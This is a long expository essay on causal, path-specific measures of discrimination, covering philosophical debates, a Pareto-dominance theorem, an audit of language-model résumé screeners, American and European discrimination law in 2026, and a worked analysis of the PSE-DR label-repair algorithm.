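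In Weinberger's own view, such experiments manipulate a signal of race. In a 2004 study, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers résumés with stereotypically black or white names and compared the rates of callbacks. The names mattered only because they reliably indicated race. The researchers left out Maurice and Jerome, which are disproportionately African American names, because survey respondents did not perceive them that way. Changing the signal to what it would have been for a white applicant tests the effect of race on the employer without changing anyone's race.

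This is compatible with race being a social construct. Weinberger compares race to the authenticity of a painting, whose value is also a social construct. A researcher can test how authenticity affects the price by presenting an original as a forgery, even though the painting remains an original. But the proposal deals mainly with cases where somebody detects a person's race. Weinberger says redlining is more complicated, so the reply supports the direct effect but not the indirect one.

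In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues think Weinberger concedes too much, because if names, clothes, universities and fields of work are all mere signals of gender, little remains for gender to consist of. They accept that such attributes partly constitute gender and put them in a separate, more detailed causal model.

In their example, a bird trained to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson object. "Red" and "crimson" belong to two models of the same event, and a rule called an alignment lists the shades that count as red. The bird pecked because the object was red, even though nobody can turn a red object blue without changing its shade. Similarly, gender causes a rejection if some change in the detailed attributes both amounts to a change of gender and alters the outcome.

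This gives a single answer only if all such changes have roughly the same effect, a condition called causal consistency. Changing a name from Anne to Andrew and changing a college from Barnard, a women's college, to Columbia both make it more likely that the applicant is a man, but an employer may react to them differently. Somebody then has to decide how to combine the effects, such as by taking their average or maximum. Mossé and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly a moral choice, as is the choice of which groups of men and women to compare.

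Their reply defends the claim that sex caused a rejection, but it doesn't necessarily defend the Berkeley graph. They keep a category and its constituents in separate models. If department choice partly constitutes sex, it belongs in the detailed model, and the other model has no path from sex through department. Computing an effect along that path therefore requires assuming that department choice is an effect of sex and not part of it. This assumption is easier to defend for a single application than for a person's name or way of dressing, but the data cannot establish it. Phenomenal World (2019) likewise found that sorting paths into fair and unfair ones does not fully answer Kohler-Hausmann, who challenges the nodes and arrows themselves.

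### Fair policies that are worse on every goal

Nilforoshan and colleagues raise a different problem. They prove that even if the causal graph and the sorting of paths into permissible and impermissible are correct, and the effects are fully known, the resulting policies are almost always inferior to some alternative.

A college with a limited number of places is choosing an admissions policy. Everyone who evaluates the policy wants more graduates and more students from an underrepresented group, but they disagree about how much weight the second goal deserves. A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if all of them prefer another policy that stays within the same limit on places. The theorem is that for almost every distribution of applicants, every policy that satisfies path-specific fairness is strongly Pareto dominated.

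This is because an undominated policy has too few adjustable quantities to meet the requirements of path-specific fairness. Such a policy ranks the applicants within each group by the expected benefit of admitting them and accepts those above a threshold, which may differ between groups. With two groups there are two thresholds, and because the college has a fixed number of places to fill, setting one determines the other. Path-specific fairness adds further equations, one for each category of applicant. The thresholds could satisfy all of them only by coincidence, and after a tiny change in the pool of applicants they no longer would. "Almost every" is a technical term here, meaning that the exceptions are as negligible as the chance that an idealised dart hits the exact centre of a target.

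The theorem has several conditions:

- The evaluators agree on which applicants are worth admitting at all, and on the ranking within each group.
- The benefit of admitting an applicant varies continuously, without clusters of applicants who have exactly the same value.
- Fairness holds exactly, and separately within categories of applicants. At least two of these categories must be able to contain members of every group.

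The theorem as stated does not cover the criterion of Zhang and colleagues, which limits a group average and tolerates effects up to τ.

The paper also simulates 100,000 applicants, a third of whom belong to the underrepresented group. Race influences educational opportunities, which influence academic preparation and test scores. Preparation also raises the test score and the chance of graduating. The college sees only race and the test score, and it can admit half of the applicants. It may consider race directly, as in affirmative action, and race may also influence admissions through preparation. The impermissible path runs from race through opportunities directly to the test score, and represents coaching and cultural bias in the test.

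If fairness along this path must hold for every combination of race and score, the college's best remaining policy is a lottery that gives every applicant a 50% chance of admission. About 16,700 places then go to the underrepresented group. With a separate score threshold for each group, the college could admit more students from that group and also produce more graduates.

The proof that admission must be a lottery starts with the applicants who have the highest chance of admission. Fairness requires their chance to equal the average chance of the people they might have been if race had changed along the impermissible path. Since no one's chance is higher, all of those people must have the same chance. In the simulation, an applicant with any given score might have had any other score, so everyone must have the same chance. If the college also recorded age, and race had no influence on age,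 it could base admission on age but on nothing else. An exception arises if a change of race would shift every score by exactly the same amount, because thresholds that differ by this amount are then fair. Nilforoshan and colleagues consider such uniform effects unlikely.

The college receives a single score that reflects both coaching and preparation, so it cannot ignore coaching without also ignoring preparation. A college with a separate measure of preparation could do better than a lottery, provided that race did not influence that measure along the impermissible path.

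Zhang and colleagues use a group average and a tolerance, but the conflict remains in this example. Suppose the college admits the top half of the underrepresented group by test score. The simulation's published equations imply that changing race along the impermissible path would raise that group's admission rate by about 13 points, well above the usual tolerance of five. A threshold policy would pass only if the college admitted a few percent of the group or more than about 85% of it. Any other policy that passed would be dominated.

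A defender of path-specific fairness can reply that the condition was not meant to maximise the number of graduates. An applicant who loses a place because of a biased test has a complaint, however many degrees the policy produces. Nilforoshan and colleagues describe the alternative, choosing policies by their expected outcomes, as consequentialist, and acknowledge that it requires difficult estimates of those outcomes and of people's preferences. The reply is weaker when the fair policy also gives the disadvantaged group fewer places, as the lottery does.

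The policy that beats the lottery uses a different threshold for each group, so it depends directly on race, and a university that regards the direct path as impermissible cannot adopt it. This is now a practical obstacle in the United States. A later article by Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, *what is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters*, describes the Supreme Court case against Harvard's admissions as having ended affirmative action.

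### What to decide before using the graph

Whether the path through department is permissible depends partly on whose decision is being examined, even though the causal graph is the same in each case. A department's committee chooses among the people who apply to it and has no control over who applies elsewhere, so it can reasonably say that it is not responsible for the path. The university as a whole cannot say this, because it allocates places to departments.

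Before computing any effect, the user must therefore decide which decision-maker the labels represent and which influences that decision-maker must justify. The user must also set a default for attributes that nobody has reviewed, choose between fairness on average and fairness for each kind of applicant, and decide whether to treat department as an effect of sex. The user can then use the graph and the records to find how large each effect is and whether the choices contradict one another, as they did for the university that approved of department choice but not of the steering that influenced it.

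## Résumé screening: how discrimination law sorts the paths

An employer must follow discrimination law when sorting causal paths, whereas a university has some freedom to use its own principles. In the United States, an employer whose hiring rates differ by race or sex can defend itself by showing that the gap comes from a genuine job requirement. Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, use this legal distinction to audit AI models that screen résumés. They measure effects on the models' scores rather than repairing labels, but both tasks require sorting the paths first.

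### How PopResume measures each path

The dataset contains 60,884 synthetic résumés for nurses, schoolteachers, software developers, accountants and construction labourers. Yu and colleagues took the gender, race, age, state and education of employed people aged 18 to 44 from a national census survey and predicted their years of work experience using a long-running household survey. They drew first names according to gender and age, and surnames according to race. Fixed rules then turned each profile into a résumé with invented schools and employers. Many earlier audits changed only the name on an otherwise identical résumé. Those audits cannot show how much of a gap runs through qualifications, because changing only the name breaks the link between gender and qualifications.

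Yu and colleagues treat education and experience as business necessities and names and state of residence as redlining attributes. A path that runs through both kinds of attribute counts as redlining, and any remaining effect is direct.

Let A(d, r, b) be the average score when the direct arrow carries the value d, the redlining attributes respond to r and the qualifications respond to b. With + for men and − for women, the effects are

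Direct = A(+, −, −) − A(−, −, −)

Redlining = ½[A(+, +, −) − A(+, −, −)] + ½[A(+, +, +) − A(+, −, +)]

Business necessity = ½[A(+, −, +) − A(+, −, −)] + ½[A(+, +, +) − A(+, +, −)]

Each indirect effect has two halves, one for each order in which redlining attributes and qualifications can change. The three effects always add up to the total effect, because both indirect effects start with the direct arrow already set to men. Zhang and colleagues instead leave the direct arrow set to the disadvantaged group. In the loan example where a good postcode added 0.3 for white applicants but 0.2 for black applicants, the redlining effect is 0.15 under PopResume's formulas and 0.10 under Zhang and colleagues' definition.

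Four language models scored text résumés from 0 to 100 for their fit with a job description: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Four models that can read images (Qwen2.5-VL 7B, InternVL2 8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) scored pictures of the résumés, with and without a generated photo of the applicant. All are well behind the leading models of late 2026. The table gives some of the effects of gender on the score, in points, with positive numbers favouring men.

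| Model and résumés | Total | Direct | Redlining | Business necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, software developers, text | −0.03 | −0.88 | −0.78 | 1.63 |
| Llama 3.1, teachers, text | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, nurses, with photo | 0.29 | −0.14 | 0.60 | −0.18 |
| InternVL2, construction labourers, no photo | 0.07 | 0.14 | −0.07 | 0.01 |
| InternVL2, construction labourers, with photo | 7.16 | 7.36 | −0.39 | 0.19 |

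In the first row, men gain from their qualifications about as much as women gain along the other two paths, so an audit of the total effect alone would detect no disparity. Yu and colleagues found a direct effect hidden in this way in 6 of 120 combinations of model, occupation, résumé format and sensitive attribute. In 53 combinations, both the redlining and the business-necessity effects differed significantly from zero.

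They also report direct discrimination in 49 of the 80 combinations without photos, but this figure is doubtful. These résumés do not state the applicant's gender or race, so a model can respond to either only through the résumé's contents, mainly names. If the analysis recorded those contents exactly, the direct effect would be zero. Yu and colleagues reduced first names to broad types such as male-typical, female-typical and neutral, and education to three levels. If a model scores a doctorate above a master's degree, both in the top level, part of that difference can appear as a direct effect of gender. Few men have female-typical names, which also makes it hard to estimate how men would score with women's names. For accountants' text résumés, Gemini has a direct effect of 5.3 points in favour of men and a redlining effect of 6.2 points in favour of women. Since both effects depend largely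 on the model inferring gender from the same names, such large opposite effects look more like an estimation problem than two kinds of discrimination.

Photos give better evidence because they show gender directly. Adding a photo noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons, although the generated photos may also differ in hairstyle or glasses.

Statistically significant effects can also be very small. One of the 53 combinations has a redlining effect of 0.007 points out of 100. A threshold like τ would exclude such cases.

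### Legal categories and causal paths

The legal categories correspond roughly to paths as follows.

| Path | United States | EU and UK |
|---|---|---|
| Direct arrow | Disparate treatment | Direct discrimination |
| Through a neutral criterion | Disparate impact | Indirect discrimination |
| Through a justified criterion | Business necessity | Objective justification |

American rules on employment discrimination come from Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against an employer that required a high-school education or a pass in an intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded black applicants and neither was significantly related to job performance, so they were unlawful even without an intention to discriminate. The path from race through education to hiring was therefore impermissible. PopResume puts education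 on the permissible path for all five occupations, including construction labourers, for whom a degree may be as irrelevant as the diploma was at Duke Power. Its business-necessity effect also combines education with experience, so an auditor cannot separate the two. Yu and colleagues call their sorting of the paths one plausible choice among several.

*Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, sets out the three steps of a disparate-impact case. First, the claimant must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

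In the first step, a court considers what would happen if the employer dropped the practice. A path-specific effect instead describes what would happen if the applicants' attributes changed and the practice stayed. In the loan example with unequal postcode bonuses, ignoring postcodes would reduce the gap from 0.36 to 0.18. Using postcodes therefore accounts for 0.18 of the gap, which is more than the redlining effect under either definition.

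Whether a causal path is direct or indirect also doesn't show whether discrimination was intentional. An employer that rejects certain postcodes to keep out black applicants commits disparate treatment, even though the effect runs through postcode. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view in *CHEZ* (2015), which concerned a Bulgarian electricity company that placed meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mainly Roma district. The court said the practice would be direct discrimination if the company had adopted it for reasons connected with the residents' ethnic origin. Conversely, an audit may show a direct effect only because the records omit a relevant attribute.

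The third step depends on a practice that the employer does not use and that is therefore outside the causal graph. Suppose a job-related test produces a gap of ten percentage points in hiring, and an equally good test would produce a gap of four. The claimant is complaining about the extra six points. Zhang and colleagues' method must classify the path through the test as either permissible, which leaves all ten points in the labels, or impermissible, which reduces the effect to τ regardless of the gap the other test would produce.

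The burden of proof determines what happens to an attribute that nobody has justified or condemned. Once a claimant has shown a disparate impact, the employer loses unless it justifies the practice. This resembles the rule for resolving variables, which treats a path as impermissible until somebody defends it. If courts presume that practices are job-related, the default is closer to that of a redlining list, which forbids only the paths that run through listed attributes.

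### American law in late 2026

Since 2025 the federal government has been moving towards that second default. Under Executive Order 14281, agencies must give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program reports. In September 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, announced that it would end its disparate-impact investigations, according to a letter from Representative Bobby Scott. Neither step made a previously unlawful path lawful, but workers harmed by a neutral criterion can no longer expect the EEOC to pursue their case.

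The Department of Justice (2025) went further in December, removing disparate-impact liability from its rules under Title VI, which covers race, colour and national origin in federally funded programmes. Under these rules, a path through a neutral criterion is now impermissible only if it reflects intentional discrimination.

In a June 2026 opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel concludes that the EEOC's reading of Title VII is unconstitutional because it pressures employers to make decisions by race. The Office instead reads Title VII as treating disparate impact only as evidence of likely intentional discrimination. Under this reading, aptitude tests, background checks and school requirements are presumptively job-related, and an employer needs only a rational business reason for them. Claimants must prove both that the practice caused the disparity and that an equally effective alternative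 exists.

If courts adopted this reading, most paths through qualifications would become permissible by default. PopResume's redlining path would split in two, because an employer could easily give a job-related reason for preferring applicants who live nearby but could hardly give one for preferring certain first names.

The opinion, however, binds only the EEOC, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that it does not amend Title VII or end private lawsuits and claims under state law. An employer that relied on the opinion alone to sort its paths could therefore still lose in court. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* reports that former EEOC leaders also dispute the opinion's reasoning. They argue that the Supreme Court has long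 treated the bans on disparate treatment and disparate impact as compatible, and that the Office relies heavily on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined.

In October 2026 the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records, which Colvin (2026), in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*, describes as best practices for employers. The vote removes a federal warning about the path from race through a criminal record to hiring, though a court can still find that path unlawful. The EEOC also plans to withdraw its part of the Uniform Guidelines of 1978, which set out how employers can prove that a selection test is job-related. Its agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. The withdrawal would remove the standard procedure for showing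 that a path is permissible, but it would not reclassify any path.

### European and British law

EU law starts from the stricter default. The Racial Equality Directive of 2000 defines indirect discrimination as an apparently neutral criterion that puts people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless a legitimate aim justifies it and the means are appropriate and necessary. A 2006 directive applies the same test to sex discrimination in employment. Once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove it did not discriminate. Britain's Equality Act 2010 similarly requires the employer to show that a criterion is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

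Under these tests, a path through education is permissible only if the employer shows that it needs the education requirement, as well as that education is connected with the job. To show need, the employer must prove that no less discriminatory alternative would do. A multinational employer could therefore need different lists of impermissible paths in different countries, even for the same résumés.

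### Whether changing labels by group is lawful

Label repair carries its own legal risk because the developer changes recorded outcomes taking into account people's race or sex. The closest American case is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done better, and the Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment. An employer may do this only with a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. Since 1991, Title VII has also forbidden employers to adjust employment test scores by race or sex.

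The Office of Legal Counsel goes beyond *Ricci* and considers even a racially neutral measure intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that view, giving postcode less weight for every applicant could be unlawful if the developer did it to narrow a racial gap.

A developer can defend label repair by distinguishing it from *Ricci*, where New Haven's firefighters lost a chance of promotion. Changing a label in a training set doesn't take a job from the person the record describes. The majority in *Ricci* also said that employers may consider, before using a test, how to design it to be fair to people of every race. A developer who repairs the data before training a classifier can argue that this is part of designing the test. The argument is weaker if the classifier receives race as an input, because it can then apply different rules to new applicants of different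 races.

A second argument is that if the old decisions gave white applicants an unjustified bonus through the direct path, removing it brings the labels closer to what an employer that ignored race would have decided. The Office accepts, at most, race-based decisions that remedy specific instances of past discrimination. Label repair fits this condition poorly because it estimates an average effect and does not identify who was harmed. Evidence about individual decisions would strengthen the case.

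The repair of indirect paths is harder to defend, and the method can make it harder to defend than it needs to be. In the formula of Zhang and colleagues, the effect through postcode depends only on the approval probabilities of black applicants. In the original loan example, one could halve this effect to 0.05 by reducing the bonus for a good postcode from 0.2 to 0.1 for black applicants alone and adding 0.03 to all their approval probabilities to keep their average at 0.32. Black applicants in good postcodes would then be 17 points less likely to get a loan than white applicants with the same postcode and income, up from 10 points before the repair. They could fairly complain that the repair treated them worse because of their race. Changing the weight of postcode equally for both groups would avoid this complaint, but not the Office's objection to the purpose.

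American employers have also lost some protection for voluntary corrections. Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) explains that the EEOC rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action in June 2026, and that employers can no longer defend themselves by showing they relied on those guidelines in good faith. J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026) notes that the Supreme Court decisions in *Weber* and *Johnson* still stand. Those decisions allow some voluntary plans that consider race or sex, but neither case concerned training data.

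Measuring the effects is legally much safer than changing the labels. In July 2025 even the current administration's attorney general advised recipients of federal funds to evaluate the racial impact of neutral criteria, according to Pillsbury's *US DOJ Rescinds Disparate Impact Rule*. The EU's AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems, which include résumé screeners, process sensitive data such as ethnic origin where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This permits using the data, but a correction that disadvantages somebody because of ethnic origin could still be direct discrimination. EU law allows positive action to compensate for disadvantages, but the Court of Justice has rejected automatic preferences for one sex. A repair that only removes an unjustified bonus is therefore easier to defend in Europe than one that adds a bonus for the other group.

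## Census income records: changing the labels as little as possible

Once a user has sorted the paths and set a threshold, many sets of labels would meet it, including those produced by approving every applicant or by approving half of them by lottery. Label repair searches among these for the set closest to the recorded decisions. Zhang and colleagues call their repair algorithm PSE-DR and test it on the Adult dataset, where the label is whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

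### The repair algorithm

PSE-DR takes the same inputs as the discovery algorithm PSE-DD and runs as follows:

1. Run PSE-DD, and return the records unchanged if it finds no discrimination.
2. Infer the causal graph and estimate each variable's probability table from the records.
3. If the data do not determine the indirect effect, remove arrows from the graph until they do.
4. Replace the decision's table, P(y | parents of Y), with the closest table that keeps the effects within τ.
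5. Multiply the new table by the unchanged tables of the other variables, and generate a new dataset from the resulting joint distribution.

"Closest" in step 4 has an exact meaning. Let v be one complete kind of record, such as "black, good postcode, low income, approved", with original probability P(v) and new probability P′(v). The algorithm minimises

Σ (P′(v) − P(v))²

over all kinds of record, subject to four limits:

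SE_d(s+, s−) ≤ τ, SE_d(s−, s+) ≤ τ, SE_i(s+, s−) ≤ τ, SE_i(s−, s+) ≤ τ.

SE_d is the direct effect, and SE_i is the effect through redlining attributes. As in PSE-DD, the algorithm also checks each effect with the groups swapped, to prevent reverse discrimination.

This is a quadratic program because the quantity to minimise contains squares of the unknowns, while the limits contain only sums of them with fixed weights. In the loan example, the unknowns are the eight approval probabilities. The tables for race, postcode and income stay fixed, so the new probability of each kind of record is a known number times one of these unknowns, and the effects are weighted sums of them. The problem is therefore convex, which means that any local minimum is also the global minimum, and a solver can find it in polynomial time. If the repair also changed the postcode table, the unknowns would multiply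 one another and this guarantee would no longer hold.

A solution always exists, even with more than two racial groups, because giving every kind of applicant the same chance of approval makes all the effects zero. Correcting the difference between black and white applicants can bring back one between black and Asian applicants, so Zhang and colleagues put the limits for all groups into a single program.

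### The Adult census records

The journal article uses a version of Adult with 48,842 records and 11 attributes, including age, education, occupation, working hours and marital status. Zhang and colleagues learned the graph with the PC algorithm, which removes the link between two variables if they are independent given some set of other variables. They reduced each attribute to two values because the data were sparse, and this also saves time. A companion paper, *Achieving Non-Discrimination in Data Release* (Zhang, Wu and Wu, 2016), reports that the PC algorithm took 52 seconds on the two-valued data and 75 minutes on the original values.

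Statistical tests alone often cannot determine which way an arrow points, so the researchers sorted the attributes into three tiers and allowed no arrow from a later tier to an earlier one. The first tier contained sex, age, race and native country, the second contained education and marital status, and the third contained everything else.

Sex was the sensitive attribute and marital status the redlining attribute. Before the repair, the direct effect was 0.025 and the indirect effect was 0.175. An indirect effect of 0.175 means that the share of women with a high income would rise by 17.5 percentage points if they had men's distribution of marital status, which is nearly the whole gap between men and women in this dataset. The indirect effect includes every path through marital status, even those that continue through working hours.

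The size of this effect depends on the tiers. Because they place marital status before income, the graph cannot represent high earners being more likely to marry or stay married. If they are, some of the 17.5 points is an effect of income on marriage. Income class is also an unusual label for this method, because it results from many decisions by employers and the person rather than from a single decision, such as a bank's approval of a loan.

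After the repair at τ = 0.05, the direct effect was 0.013 and the indirect effect was 0.049. The direct effect was already within the limit before the repair, but it changed because women's probabilities appear in the formulas for both effects, so altering them to reduce the indirect effect also changes the direct one. Men's probabilities do not appear in the formula for the indirect effect on women. Unless one of the limits against reverse discrimination was also binding, the program would have left men's probabilities unchanged, and marital status would have kept its full influence on men's labels.

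### Comparison with three older methods

Zhang and colleagues measured how distorted the data was with a chi-square statistic (χ²), which adds up the differences between the old and new counts of each kind of record. Higher values mean more distortion.

| Method | Direct effect | Indirect effect | χ² (ten thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSE-DR | 0.013 | 0.049 | 1.038 |
| Disparate-impact removal | 0.001 | 0.050 | 4.964 |
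| Local massaging | −0.142 | 0.288 | 1.924 |
| Local preferential sampling | −0.142 | 0.174 | 1.292 |

*Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman and colleagues, 2014) describes disparate-impact removal, a method that alters the attributes. It replaces each person's value, ranked within their own group, with the value at the same rank in a compromise between the groups' distributions. In the paper's invented example, women's test scores average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men's average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. The compromise distribution has an average of 475 and a standard deviation of 75. A woman with 750 points and a man with 500 are both two standard deviations above their group's average, so both receive 625.

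The order of people within each group stays the same, which helps a classifier keep choosing the stronger candidates. A parameter λ determines how far each value moves, from 0 for no change to 1 for full repair. λ has no fixed relation to τ, so Zhang and colleagues tried several values of λ and reported the one whose result came closest to 0.05. The high distortion is unsurprising because the method adjusts working hours in the same way as marital status, and so removes differences that PSE-DR is designed to keep.

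The two local methods come from *Handling Conditional Discrimination* (Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders), which adapted techniques described in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011). Massaging ranks people by how likely they seem to deserve a favourable label, then flips the labels of those near the borderline. Preferential sampling duplicates some borderline records and drops others, without changing any labels.

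The local versions first divide people by an attribute that may explain part of the gap. Suppose a university's medicine programme accepts 15% of women and 25% of men, while computer science accepts 35% and 45%. Žliobaitė and colleagues treat the average for each programme, 20% for medicine and 40% for computer science, as the correct rate. If 80% of women apply to medicine and 80% of men to computer science, the correct rates would lead to 24% of women and 36% of men being accepted overall. Of the original 22-point gap, 12 points count as explained and 10 as discrimination.

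On Adult, both local methods overcorrected. A direct effect of −0.142 means that women would now do 14 points worse if treated as men. Massaging also increased the effect through marital status from 0.175 to 0.288, while sampling left it almost unchanged. The methods assume that all the discrimination in the records is direct, so they attribute the gap to sex itself, although according to the graph it mostly runs through marital status. These results partly reflect a difference in aims, since neither method is designed to limit effects along particular paths.

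PSE-DR's lead over preferential sampling is also less certain than the table suggests. In the 2016 preprint, Zhang and colleagues reported the same effects but a higher χ² for PSE-DR (1.620) than for preferential sampling (1.292). The preprint lists 65,123 records in Adult, which may explain the difference. Disparate-impact removal had by far the highest distortion in both versions.

A looser threshold reduces the distortion, but not by much:

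| τ | Direct effect | Indirect effect | χ² (ten thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.008 | 0.024 | 1.247 |
| 0.05 | 0.012 | 0.049 | 1.038 |
| 0.075 | 0.019 | 0.074 | 1.029 |
| 0.1 | 0.024 | 0.100 | 0.819 |

The indirect effect always ends just below τ, as expected if the repair changes the labels only as much as the limit requires. With a single binding limit, the squared distance that the program minimises grows with the square of the required reduction. Raising τ from 0.025 to 0.1 halves that reduction, from 0.15 to 0.075, so the squared distance should fall by about three quarters, but the χ² falls by only a third. Some of the measured distortion therefore probably comes from generating a new dataset from the graph, and would be present even without a repair.

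### Repairing the loan example

The loan example is small enough to solve by hand. Both impermissible effects are 0.10 and have to fall to 0.05. The program gives these approval probabilities:

| Postcode, income | Black, before | Black, after | White, before | White, after | White advantage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, high | 0.70 | 0.602 | 0.80 | 0.799 | 0.197 |
| Good, low | 0.30 | 0.235 | 0.40 | 0.397 | 0.162 |
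| Bad, high | 0.50 | 0.527 | 0.60 | 0.566 | 0.039 |
| Bad, low | 0.10 | 0.118 | 0.20 | 0.085 | −0.033 |

The new table meets the limits. Weighting the last column by black applicants' shares of the four rows gives a direct effect of 0.12 × 0.197 + 0.18 × 0.162 + 0.28 × 0.039 − 0.42 × 0.033 = 0.05. A good postcode now adds 0.075 for black applicants with a high income and 0.117 for those with a low income. Since 40% have a high income, the average is 0.10. Giving black applicants white applicants' postcodes would move half of them to a good one, so the postcode effect is 0.05.

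Yet the gap in approval rates only narrows from 0.28 to 0.274, as the rate falls from 0.60 to 0.5853 for white applicants and from 0.32 to 0.3116 for black applicants. The repair was supposed to halve two effects that together made up 0.20 of the gap. It also leaves black applicants with slightly fewer loans than before.

Among applicants with a good postcode and a high income, the white advantage rises from 10 points to almost 20. Among white applicants, those with a bad postcode and a low income lose the most, and their chance of a loan falls by more than half.

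### How the measure of change affects the result

One cause is the way the program counts changes. For the loan data, the squared distance works out as

½ Σ P(q | s)² · (change in approval probability)²,

where q is a combination of postcode and income and the sum runs over both races and all four combinations. The share of applicants in each cell appears squared. Halving the number of people in a cell therefore makes it four times cheaper to change their approval probability by a given amount.

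White applicants with a bad postcode and a low income make up 8% of white applicants, so their weight is 0.0064. Those with a good postcode and a high income make up 48%, so their weight is 0.2304. The direct effect uses black applicants' shares, which are 42% and 12% for the same two combinations. A change to the rarer group's probability is therefore penalized 1/36 as much as the same change to the common group's, and it reduces the direct effect 3.5 times as much. The program cuts the rarer group's probability by 11.5 points and the common group's by 0.1.

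In the extreme case, some black applicants but no white applicants have a certain combination of attributes. Changing the approval probability for white applicants with that combination would change no labels but would still reduce the measured direct effect. The program could then satisfy the limit partly by changing a probability that applies to no one in the data.

The distance also depends on attributes that play no part in the decision. In Zhang and colleagues' general formula, each weight is a sum of squared probabilities over every recorded variable. Suppose the bank also records the branch where people applied, which has no influence on approval. If black applicants are spread evenly over ten branches and white applicants all use one, each black cell splits into ten equal parts and its weight falls to a tenth of what it was. Changing black applicants' labels then adds only a tenth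 as much to the distance as before.

Weighting by the shares instead of their squares would improve the loan repair somewhat. The gap would fall to 0.255, and black applicants' approval rate would rise slightly. This is still far from removing half of the two effects, so the weights are only part of the explanation.

### Limits that apply to only one group

The larger cause is that the limits apply only to effects measured on black applicants. The direct effect can also be measured using white applicants' postcodes and incomes. Both versions are 0.10 before the repair, but the version for white applicants rises to 0.149 afterwards. This means that white applicants would lose almost 15 points if the bank treated them as black, compared with 10 before.

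The program limits effects measured on white applicants, but those limits don't constrain the repair here. SE_d(s−, s+) is what white applicants would gain from being treated as black. They would lose, so the value is negative, at −0.10 before the repair and −0.149 after it, and stays below the limit of 0.05. The postcode effect is also negative, since white applicants would have lost 10 points before the repair from living where black applicants live, and would lose 13 after it.

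The remedy is to require each effect to lie between −τ and τ for both groups. These limits are still linear, so the problem remains a quadratic program. The table compares the result with a simple rule that halves the bank's bonuses for everyone, to 0.05 for being white and 0.1 for a good postcode. It starts from a base of 0.18 to keep the overall approval rate at 46%.

| Repair | Approval gap | Direct effect, measured on black / white applicants | Both impermissible paths together | Squared distance (PSE-DR = 1) | Labels changed per 1,000 |
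|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 | 0.10 / 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| PSE-DR as printed | 0.274 | 0.05 / 0.149 | 0.19 | 1 | 27 |
| Limits on both groups | 0.204 | 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.11 | 5.4 | 66 |
| Halved bonuses | 0.18 | 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.10 | 6.7 | 62 |

The table shows the direct effects for white applicants as losses. The fourth column shows how much black applicants' approval rate would rise if the bank treated them as white and they also had white applicants' postcodes. PSE-DR reduces the effect through each path alone to 0.05, but the effect through both together is still 0.19, because the repair moves much of the white advantage to people with good postcodes, where few black applicants live. An applicant who changed on both paths at once would receive nearly all of the original benefit.

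The rule with halved bonuses leaves a gap of 0.18, of which 0.08 comes from income and 0.05 from each impermissible path. Most people would probably expect this from a repair at τ = 0.05. The rule scores badly on squared distance because it changes the probabilities of large groups, yet it alters fewer labels than the program with limits on both groups. Which repair changes the labels least can therefore depend on whether one measures squared distance or counts altered labels.

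The published results for Adult use effects measured on women, so they would not show whether the repair had increased the same effects measured on men.

### Effects that cancel out

A path-specific effect is an average, so it can be small even when the path strongly influences many people. In the repaired loan data, black applicants with a bad postcode and a low income are 3.3 points more likely to get a loan than similar white applicants. That group is large, and its advantage offsets part of the 16 to 20 point disadvantage of other black applicants. Limits on both groups would not prevent this, as white applicants would still have an 11-point advantage in two of the four rows of the table.

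The companion paper gives an example of complete cancellation. A university admits students to computer science and electrical engineering, and each applicant has a low or high test score.

| Subject, score | Women applying | Men applying | Women admitted | Men admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science, low | 450 | 150 | 30% | 36% |
| Computer science, high | 300 | 100 | 50% | 40% |
| Electrical engineering, low | 600 | 200 | 40% | 45% |
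| Electrical engineering, high | 300 | 100 | 60% | 50% |

The university admits about 43% of both sexes, and the rates are equal within each subject too. The direct effect on women is −0.2 percentage points, so PSE-DD would report no discrimination and PSE-DR would return the records unchanged. But sex does affect the decisions, because women with low scores are admitted less often than similar men, and women with high scores are admitted more often. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the advantage for high-scoring women could be tokenism, with the university rejecting some strong men to protect itself against a claim of discrimination.

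Indirect effects can cancel in the same way. If a good postcode helped applicants with high incomes and harmed those with low incomes, the average effect could be zero even though the bank used postcode in every decision. Effects through two redlining attributes can also cancel if they have opposite signs, because the algorithm computes one effect for all the paths through any redlining attribute.

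### Limiting the direct effect in every subgroup

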